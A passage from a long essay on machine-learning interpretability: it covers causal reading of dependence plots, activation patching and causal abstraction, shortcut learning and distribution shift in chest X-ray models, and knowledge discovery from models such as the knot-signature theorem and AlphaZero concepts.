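A plot that varies one feature while holding fixed another feature it influences can miss part of the first feature's effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* gives the example of a model that predicts graduates' starting salaries from their parents' income and their school's funding. Suppose each extra $1,000 of parental income directly adds $100 to the predicted salary, and also adds $400 to school funding, which raises the predicted salary by another $200. The partial dependence plot holds funding fixed, so it shows an effect of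 $100 instead of the total of $300.

Adding more inputs to a model can also create a false relationship, so it is not always safe to include everything available. Suppose income and carefulness with money are unrelated among loan applicants, and a lender approves anyone who has plenty of either. Approved borrowers with low incomes must then be careful, so income and carefulness are negatively correlated among approved borrowers. A model that includes approval as an input could therefore make higher income look like a cause of carelessness.

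### What the data cannot supply

Zhao and Hastie tried the method on house prices in 506 suburban areas of Boston. They trained three kinds of black-box model to predict the median price from air pollution, crime, distance to employment centres and other inputs. To read the plots causally, they assumed that pollution did not cause any of the other inputs and that those inputs blocked every back-door path. They say these assumptions were their subjective judgement.

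The plots suggested that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a fairly high level, after which prices drop. Zhao and Hastie don't claim that the drop is causal, because an unmeasured confounder could explain it. The effect of distance was more surprising. Areas further from the employment centres had higher prices on average, but with the other inputs held fixed, the model predicted lower prices further out, with most of the difference very close to the centres.

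Their other examples show that the choice of model also matters. In data on 398 car models, some black boxes linked slower acceleration to better fuel economy and others linked it to worse, with the other inputs held fixed. At most one of the conflicting curves can show the true effect, even if the causal assumptions are correct. In data on 39,797 news articles, how often people shared an article varied by up to 30% with the emotional tone of its headline, but the plot that adjusted for other inputs showed an effect of at most 10%.

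Researchers can check some of the requirements with their data, such as whether the model is accurate and whether the data include enough unvaccinated frail people for the model to learn their risk. They generally can't use the same data to check whether they have missed a common cause, and they usually need outside knowledge to decide which variable causes which. Zhao and Hastie illustrate the problem of direction with students' grades. A teacher can use grades to estimate how long students studied, but adding five points to a student's grade doesn't change how long that student studied.

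A randomised experiment avoids the problem of hidden common causes. If a coin toss determines who gets vaccinated, frailty, wealth and everything else have no influence on who does, so there are no back-door paths to block. Zhao and Hastie say their plots should not replace such an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

These conditions don't require the model to be interpretable. An accurate neural network with the right inputs could be used to identify causes correctly, even though the simple staining model was misleading about them. Shapley values may also describe relationships that aren't causal, even in the version that *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls "true to the data".

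### Intervening inside a network

Researchers can find out what caused a model's output much more easily than what causes events in the world, because they can rerun the model as often as they like and change one thing at a time. The standard technique for neural networks is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) connects the technique with a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, who used similar interventions to trace gender bias through the layers of a language model.

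Take a language model that has to copy a sequence. The prompt contains "A B C D" and ends some way later with "A B C", so the right next token is D. In the clean run, researchers record all the activations. In the corrupt run, they replace the earlier sequence so that there is nothing to copy. In the patched run, they use the corrupt prompt again but insert one component's activations from the clean run. If the probability of D is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupt run and 0.5 in the patched run, the component restored this share of the difference:

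$$\frac{0.5-0.1}{0.9-0.1}=0.5$$

Researchers can put a component's clean activations into the corrupt run to test whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. They can also put its corrupt activations into the clean run to test whether it is necessary. The two tests may give different results. For example, if two components can each do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other takes over. The choice of corrupt prompt can also change the result.

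*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers often claim more than such experiments support, and uses a model's refusals as an example.

| What researchers have shown | What they can conclude | What they can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | People can decode refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
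| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The change will work on other prompts |

The first row describes the probes discussed earlier, which have the same problem as the staining model. An earlier layer may represent another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The activations would then predict refusal very well without causing it. Researchers can test whether the activations cause refusal by changing them, which is much easier than experimenting on people's lungs.

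Joshi and colleagues also say that claims about what would have happened on the same prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without a change, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is harder to know what the change meant. For example, if positive reviews in the data are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, a direction that researchers label "sentiment" may be partly or wholly about topic.

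### Showing that a network follows an algorithm

Researchers often want to claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction defines this claim precisely. The network's internal states must map to the steps of the algorithm, and interventions on the network must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes this requirement as a form of consistency between two levels of description.

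For example, a network that adds three numbers might first add *a* and *b* and then add *c*. A researcher suspects that one group of units stores the sum of *a* and *b*. The network answers 6 when given 1, 2 and 3. The researcher then runs it on 4, 5 and 6, copies that group's activations and inserts them while rerunning the network on 1, 2 and 3. If the group does store *a* + *b*, it now holds 9 instead of 3, and the answer should change to 9 + 3 = 12.

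Researchers repeat this swap for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. For *m* pairs, with *x* as the original input and *x′* as the source of the swap, the interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\bigl[N(x_j;\,h\leftarrow h(x'_j))=A(x_j;\,s\leftarrow s(x'_j))\bigr]$$

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, *h* is the activity of the chosen units and *s* is the step they supposedly carry out. This test is stricter than checking whether the network adds correctly, because a network that reached its answers another way would probably fail it.

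### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit, or subset of a network's units and connections. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. People can compute this as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", among other ways.

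In this one network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. They tested only two but found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each.

The problem got worse in wider networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks with less spare capacity allow fewer competing interpretations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but say that someone would have to show this.

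Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic problem with causal abstraction. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. A perfect match could then come from the map rather than the network, much as a long enough codebook could translate random text into a meaningful message.

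They then repeated this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". The untrained models could not do the task, but interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100% when the map was complex enough. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers limited the map's complexity and checked that it fails on an untrained network.

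Most researchers do limit the map's complexity, usually by allowing only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues say this avoids the problem. But this limit relies on networks storing information linearly, which seems to be false for some concepts. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In their experiments, though, models needed less complex maps as training progressed, so the map's complexity may itself be some evidence of what a network has learned.

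Bayat Makou and colleagues found a less worrying kind of non-uniqueness. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the copying task with common or rare tokens. Circuits for one kind of token also worked on the others, even though they contained different connections, which had suggested that the models handled common and rare tokens differently. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

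The apparent specialisation seems to have come from the search method, which can drop either of two connections when only one is needed. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models that did use two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference. The tests did not cover specialisation within components or at particular positions in the text. Still, the result suggests that researchers can sometimes be right about what a network computes even if their account of which connections it uses is one of many possible accounts.

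Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. If somebody wants to stop a model from refusing harmless requests, any explanation that leads to a successful repair may be good enough. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. But if an auditor wants to know that a model has no other way to produce a dangerous answer, finding a circuit that is merely sufficient to produce one gives little reassurance.

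Rival explanations may also predict different results for interventions that nobody has tried. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and people can tell them apart only with a magnet. Similarly, researchers may need a new kind of intervention to tell two explanations of a network apart, and they may not know which kind.

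### From the model to the world

Even a complete and unique explanation of a neural network would show only what caused its output. If a network had learned to predict lung damage from finger stains, activation patching could show exactly how it did so, but that would not mean the stains caused the damage.

The usual defence of interpretability is that a model can suggest which causes to test. Lipton notes that a simple regression could reveal the association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects, and both turned out to be causal. Zhao and Hastie make the same modest claim for their plots. This is a good reason to look inside a model, but experts and lists of correlations also suggest hypotheses, so interpretability is useful here only if it leads to better ones or helps researchers find them faster.

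The philosopher Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing scientists want to understand.

Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters sit on a board, and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated even though no counter needs a majority of its own kind to stay put. Everyone could see how the model worked, but it showed only that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. It helped to explain actual segregation only after researchers found some limited evidence that such preferences affect where people live.

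Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another, Deep Patient, predicts many diseases from medical records, but nobody knows whether it has found causes or only signs of them. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. If so, the network was partly relying on doctors' decisions to order tests.

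The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Its developers suggested that its success supported a theory about hormones before birth. But some of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures, and these provide no evidence about hormones. Since the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why scientists learn much more from the first.

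This is a persuasive argument that transparency isn't enough, but a less persuasive one that it hardly matters. Critics needed some idea of which features the third network relied on before they could object that it used grooming. Sullivan accepts that scientists need to know roughly what a network relies on, and thinks heat maps can usually show this. However, some heat maps fail the randomisation tests described earlier, so even this rough knowledge can be hard to get.

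Sullivan gives transparency a larger role in a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*. She argues that when accepting a false conclusion would do more harm, scientists need both stronger external evidence and a more transparent model. This would mean, for instance, that a hospital should want to know more about a network before using it to choose treatments than before using it to pick research topics.

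Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan has misdescribed the gap. Schelling started with a mechanism and no data, and machine learning does the reverse. Jensen therefore compares machine learning models to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without explaining what produces it. A tide table based only on past records would be an example, because sailors could rely on it without knowing about the moon's gravity. On this view, a network trained on medical records already has a link to the world, but scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns it has found.

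Testing Deep Patient at another hospital would show whether its patterns also appear there, but a pattern that comes from doctors' testing habits could easily do so, since other doctors have similar habits. To find the mechanism, researchers would have to test patients whom doctors would not normally test, or change a suspected cause and see whether fewer people become ill.

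## Do interpretable models keep working in new places?

A hospital considering a model needs to know whether it will work on the hospital's own patients, but the developer has usually tested it only on patients from elsewhere. The two groups may differ in age, in how ill they are or in which machines take their X-rays. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

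Let P be the distribution of cases in the training data, Q the distribution at the new hospital, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. The model *f* then has two expected errors:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr],\qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr]$$

An ordinary held-out test estimates only R_P(f), the model's error at the original hospital. Moving the model to a new hospital changes its error by R_Q(f) − R_P(f), which may be negative if the new patients are easier to diagnose. The model with the smaller increase isn't necessarily the better choice. If one model's error rate rises from 5% to 15% and another's from 20% to 22%, the new hospital should still prefer the first, because its error rate there is lower.

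Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of shift in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. In a diversity shift, new cases fall in a range the training data didn't cover, but the inputs relate to the outcome as before. A lender's first applicants over 70 might be an example. In a correlation shift, a spurious cue stops working or reverses, as when a model relies on a label printed on X-rays and a clinic's machines don't print one.

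### A model that recognises only the hospital

Suppose a developer pools X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats much sicker patients.

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 400 |

A classifier that ignores the lungs and recognises only the hospital gives everyone at A a risk of 80% and everyone at B a risk of 20%. If it predicts pneumonia for all of A and none of B, it is right about 800 of the 1,000 patients. Its AUC for ranking sick patients above healthy ones is also high, counting ties as half. If *s* is the share of sick patients who come from A and *h* the share of healthy patients who do,

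$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+s-h}{2}=\frac{1+0.8-0.2}{2}=0.8$$

But within either hospital, the classifier assigns every patient the same risk, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. At a third hospital, it has no basis for predicting risk.

This classifier is as interpretable as a model can be, since its whole rule fits in one sentence. Being interpretable doesn't help it work in new places, but anyone who read the rule would know not to buy it.

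### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Something similar happened with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both combined. They reserved images from Indiana University's hospital network for external validation.

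| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were in Indiana, where only 39 of 3,807 images showed pneumonia, so the estimates there are imprecise.

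The pooled network's score of 0.931 is misleading because a network can raise that score by telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, and Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. The pooled network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, about the same as the networks trained at each place, despite having more data. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, slightly higher than within either hospital, so the fall from 0.931 doesn't show that it did worse on Indiana's X-rays than on the others.

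A difference in how common a disease is at each hospital may also make a network perform worse at a new one. Zech and colleagues made five new sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the disease was equally common at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had it, the network scored 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap, but a developer who picked the network with the best score at the original hospitals would probably have picked one that did worse in Indiana.

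To see how a network could tell hospitals apart, the researchers trained a separate network to do only that. It correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But the token wasn't essential. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The heat maps explain the network that recognised hospitals, so they show which cues were available to the pneumonia network but not which it used.

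The researchers also found one important cue by looking at the images themselves. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without a mistake, and the researchers later worked out that the two used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours.

### COVID-19 and what the heat maps added

Early in the pandemic, many developers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way on two datasets and tested them on images from other hospitals. In the first dataset, the positive images came from a public collection that included figures cut out of scientific papers, and the negative images came from the NIH, so anything that distinguished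 the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. In the second, all the images came from one region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on one of these datasets and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second. Choosing a more uniform source of images did not prevent the drop.

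External validation had shown that the networks failed, but not why. The positive labels might have meant different things, since an image in a journal is likely to show obvious disease, whereas a patient with a positive swab may have clear lungs. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap in performance remained.

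Heat maps suggested another reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the position of the shoulders. The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between images. Putting the marker from a positive image onto a negative one raised the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the estimate much less. The opposite marker swap also had less effect, leaving the positive image at about 99%.

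The maps therefore helped diagnose a failure the researchers already knew about, though the swaps provided stronger evidence. Such a diagnosis is useful to someone who has to repair the model, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it could have relied on the AUC of 0.76 alone.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that external validation can miss shortcuts that work at the new hospital as well. They found that differences in patients' positions carried over between datasets, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals too. If more men than women tested positive at both places, a network could score well by recognising men. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease, and that explanations should be required before hospitals use such models. Shortcuts could carry over in this way, but "a minority" is a judgement, because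 they didn't measure how much of the remaining 0.70 or 0.76 came from shortcuts.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

A held-out test may not show whether a model will keep working in new places. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification. Many different models can fit the same training data and do equally well on the held-out cases, yet behave quite differently when the data shift. Which one the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start training.

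Suppose every borrower in a lender's records has had exactly as many overdrafts as late payments. One credit score subtracts 40 points for each late payment, and another subtracts 40 for each overdraft. Both give every borrower the same result, so no test on the lender's data can distinguish them. In another country, where careful people routinely use overdrafts, a lender using the overdraft score would refuse many good customers. Anyone who reads the two scoring rules can see the difference, but they need to know about banking in that country to see that it matters.

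It is harder to know where to look in a neural network, but its internals may still help predict how it will behave on unfamiliar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers trained many small networks to judge whether brackets were balanced. A network could get every training example right either by checking only that there were as many opening as closing brackets, or by also checking that they were properly nested. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which pass only the first check. The networks tended to settle on one systematic rule or another, and patterns in how they processed familiar strings predicted which rule they would apply to unfamiliar ones.

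The prediction is encouraging because it needed no unfamiliar data. However, the internal patterns predicted the rule even in networks that didn't rely on them to carry it out, so they are more like a symptom than an explanation. Anyone who has thought of both rules can also find out which one a network uses by testing it on "))((". Looking inside would be most valuable when nobody knows the rival rules, or when nobody can get labelled examples from the new place. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues for interpretability in the second situation, but describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current methods.

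### Taking out an input that won't carry over

The lender's two scores suggest the simplest way interpretability might help. Someone who knows the second country could read the model, see that it uses overdrafts, and remove that input before the first branch opens there.

Deleting an input only works if the reader knows which relationships will hold in the new place and the remaining inputs don't reveal the deleted one. Both conditions are easier to meet with three inputs than with an X-ray. If 36 of an X-ray's 49 regions reveal the hospital, covering the metal token achieves very little. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Grote (2023) doubts that developers can remove every confounder from medical data, because there are too many candidates.

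An alternative is to leave the input alone and break its connection with the disease. Zech and colleagues did this in an experiment by making pneumonia equally common in both hospitals' images. They needed to know which hospital each image came from, but they didn't need to understand the network. This remedy requires records of the right confounder, which is one reason DeGrave and colleagues want developers to report more about how they collected their images. The remedy was also impossible in DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, because one source contained no negative images.

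These studies don't show how often people reading a model correctly choose which inputs to remove. A fair test would have experts edit a readable model before seeing any data from the new site, then compare how the edited and original models perform at that site. Repairing the asthma term in the pneumonia model shows that such editing is possible, but not that it improves predictions at another hospital.

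### Constraining the model

A developer can also restrict a model's form in advance, for example by making it add up smooth curves. This might help because it stops the model from behaving erratically where it has little data. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this with an additive model from the same general family as the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. They compared it with LightGBM, a popular black box that adds together many decision trees.

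They created the shift artificially. In each dataset, they used a search procedure to look for a connected region of cases whose outcomes a simple learning method predicted badly when trained on all the other cases. They then trained the two models on the other cases and tested them on that region. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. R² is negative if a model does worse than always guessing the average.

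They started with 40 datasets and left out those where both models failed, both did very well, or neither could learn the ordinary data. On 18 of the remaining 22, the additive model lost less R² than LightGBM. The average advantage was 0.247, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. Two datasets account for more than half of the total advantage, including one on laptop prices where LightGBM's R² fell by 2.7. The median advantage was smaller, about 0.12, but still useful.

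This is some of the best evidence that an additive form can help, but it is limited evidence for interpretability. The researchers compared their own model with only one black box, and the shift in the data didn't come from using the model in a new place. Nobody needed to understand the model for it to do well, so its advantage may come entirely from its smooth curves. The model also includes a surface for every pair of inputs, so a dataset with 20 inputs would produce 190 surfaces, which few people would read in full.

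The experiment covers only diversity shifts. A constraint on shape does not protect against a correlation shift, because a model can fit a smooth curve to a spurious cue. To prevent that, a developer would have to limit the model to stable relationships, which again requires knowing which ones are stable.

Few studies seem to compare interpretable models with black boxes on data from real new sites. Dimitriadis and colleagues say it is still largely unknown whether interpretable models generalise differently from black boxes. They mention TableShift, a collection of 15 prediction tasks with real shifts, but say it mainly compares deep networks and methods for making them more robust. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods, partly under simulated shifts, but includes no black boxes.

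DeGrave and colleagues compared simpler models with their main network at new hospitals, and the simpler models' performance fell just as much. One was a logistic regression, which people usually count as interpretable, but its inputs were 1,024 features computed by a deep network, so nobody could usefully interpret it. The result is evidence against the idea that simplicity alone protects a model, but we can't infer from it how a model with meaningful inputs would have done.

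### Recognising an unfamiliar case

The hospital might accept a model's limits if its doctors could tell when a patient falls outside them. Additive models make this fairly easy to show. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each curve over a histogram of the training data, so a reader can see, for example, that the model was trained on almost no patients over 90. Some of their curves have elaborate shapes where there are no data.

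The warning comes from the histogram, though, and a developer could supply the same histogram with a neural network. Histograms can also miss unusual combinations. A lender may have plenty of borrowers aged 22 and plenty who earn 190,000 a year, but no 22-year-olds who earn that much. An applicant with that age and income would look ordinary on the separate plots for age and income. To catch the unusual combination, somebody would have to check the plot for the pair or have a program measure how far the applicant is from the nearest past borrower.

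Grote cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues which suggests that people struggle to spot errors even in fairly simple interpretable models, because they have too much information to take in. An automatic check that rejects unfamiliar cases might therefore protect patients better than a plot that a busy doctor has to read.

### Should hospitals understand the model or test it?

Grote argues that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it threatens generalisation. Deep networks often learn shortcuts, and hospitals differ in their patients, labels and cameras, so an auditor who can't tell what a network relies on will struggle to predict where it will fail. He says transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise, since a developer could in principle train on data so varied that almost no later case would be new to the model. But he thinks this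 is unlikely to be enough in medicine, where datasets are small and privacy rules make sharing difficult.

The opposing view, which Grote calls reliabilism, is that hospitals should judge a model by how well it works. Alex John London notes that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because randomised trials have shown that patients benefit, and he thinks models should face the same kind of trial. Durán and Jongsma would also consider robustness checks, the model's record in earlier uses and the judgement of experts.

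Grote answers that drug trial results usually carry over to other hospitals better than model trial results do. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city. He gives the example of a network that outperformed eye specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand, because the lighting was poor.

This is a good argument against relying on one trial at one hospital, but it supports testing in more places at least as much as it supports interpretability. The problem in Thailand came from the lighting in the room, and an engineer who didn't know about the lighting could still have missed the problem, even with a perfect understanding of the network. Grote himself says that auditors need information from outside the model to detect some shifts.

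Local testing can be slow and expensive, which is the better objection to the reliabilists. Indiana's 3,807 X-rays contained so few cases of pneumonia that the interval for the pooled network's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A small hospital might need years to collect that many X-rays. A test can also go out of date, or fail to represent other patients at the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year beyond the first, but the periods overlapped, so time may not explain the difference.

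Monitoring has the same problem with small numbers. Suppose software misses 5% of tumours where the developer tested it but 15% at a hospital that sees 20 tumours a year. The hospital should expect three misses in the first year instead of one. If it investigates only after three misses, there is about a 40% chance that it won't investigate that year. If the software were still missing only 5% of tumours, there would be a 7.5% chance of a false alarm. Monitoring also detects the problem only after missed tumours have harmed patients.

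Grote's case is strongest here, because an explanation that revealed the fault before anyone was harmed would be very useful. But this depends on explanations revealing such faults reliably. Grote accepts that heat maps can expose glaring shortcuts but not how a model works as a whole, and he has more hope for models designed to be interpretable. Until there are better comparisons at new sites, a hospital has more reason to trust a modest local test than an interpretable model that hasn't been tested there.

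Local tests can miss some faults if they use the wrong data. Zech and colleagues describe how a network could learn to detect a collapsed lung by recognising the chest tube used to treat it. Most hospitals use such tubes, so the network might do well on old X-rays from all of them and then miss the condition in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet. A heat map could draw attention to the tube. A test on X-rays taken before treatment could also reveal the problem, provided that somebody thought about when the hospital would use the network.

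## Can people learn something new from a model, and does it hold up?

A model that fails at a new hospital may still have learned a true pattern that nobody knew about. If people can work out what the pattern is, they can write it down, check it on new cases and use it wherever it holds, without the model. The pattern can be worth knowing even if it isn't causal, just as a mathematical theorem is.

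### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that are the same for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants measure the geometry of the space around the knot. Another invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from a different branch of knot theory, and nobody knew of a connection between it and this geometry.

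Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that there was one. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the knots they had held back, against 25% for guessing, and it was never wrong by more than 2. They then calculated how sensitive the network's error *L* was to each measurement *x*ᵢ, averaged over the dataset 𝒳:

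$$r_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Three numbers stood out, all describing a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. One was λ, the length of a path that runs along the knot. The other two were the real and imaginary parts of μ, a complex number that describes a short loop around the knot. A new network given only these three numbers did as well as the original.

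The network didn't supply a formula. The mathematicians plotted the numbers against the signature and found that one combination, which they called the natural slope, made the relationship almost a straight line:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K)=\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)=\frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}$$

For example, the knot 12a52 has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.284 + 0.515*i*, so its slope is about −18.6. Its signature σ is −8, so 2σ is −16. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, as well as the whole network did.

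The team conjectured that 2σ and the slope never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the volume of the space around the knot, plus a constant. This was false, although several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians found counterexamples among knots they had built from braids for the purpose. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) shows how the conjecture fails. Each full twist added to three strands of a suitable knot lowers the slope by about 9 but lowers 2σ by only about 8, so the gap grows by about one per twist while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

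They repaired the conjecture with the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very tight part. It was also among the next most important inputs in the attribution. The final theorem is

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|\le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}$$

The proof covers every hyperbolic knot (the type studied) and does not use the network. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022), which reports on a later machine-learning search, calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result of its kind so far.

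Mathematicians might have found the relationship without a network. The sensitivity measure resembles a standard tool of classical statistics, and someone who suspected a connection could have dropped inputs from a simpler model one at a time. But nobody had found the relationship, even though the field is well studied. One widely used table of knots lists the real part of μ without its sign, which may have hidden the pattern from anyone who looked there.

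Davies, Veličković and colleagues applied the same approach to a 40-year-old conjecture about symmetric groups, which describe the ways of rearranging a list. The conjecture holds that one can calculate a certain polynomial from an unlabelled graph. Some of these graphs have more than 300,000 nodes, too many for anyone to spot patterns by eye. The attribution picked out parts of the graphs in which one type of edge was unusually common, although the network had never received the edge labels. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two pieces, and they proved that one particular split gives the polynomial. They also conjectured that every split of this type does, which would settle the original question. Their conjecture held for about three million graphs, but the first knot conjecture had also held for large datasets.

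### Teaching grandmasters

Nobody can prove a chess idea in this way, so the evidence has to come from how people play. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lack. To find candidate concepts, they compared the line of play AlphaZero selected in a given position with worse lines from its search, and looked for directions in the network's activations that were stronger along the selected line.

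Two filters removed more than 98% of the candidate concepts. The first kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6%. The second removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games could describe them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

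| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern would normally give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be significant with the larger standard error, but much less certain.

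The bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied anything else for comparison, so they may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They did make the comparison for the artificial pupil, which learned more from a concept's puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

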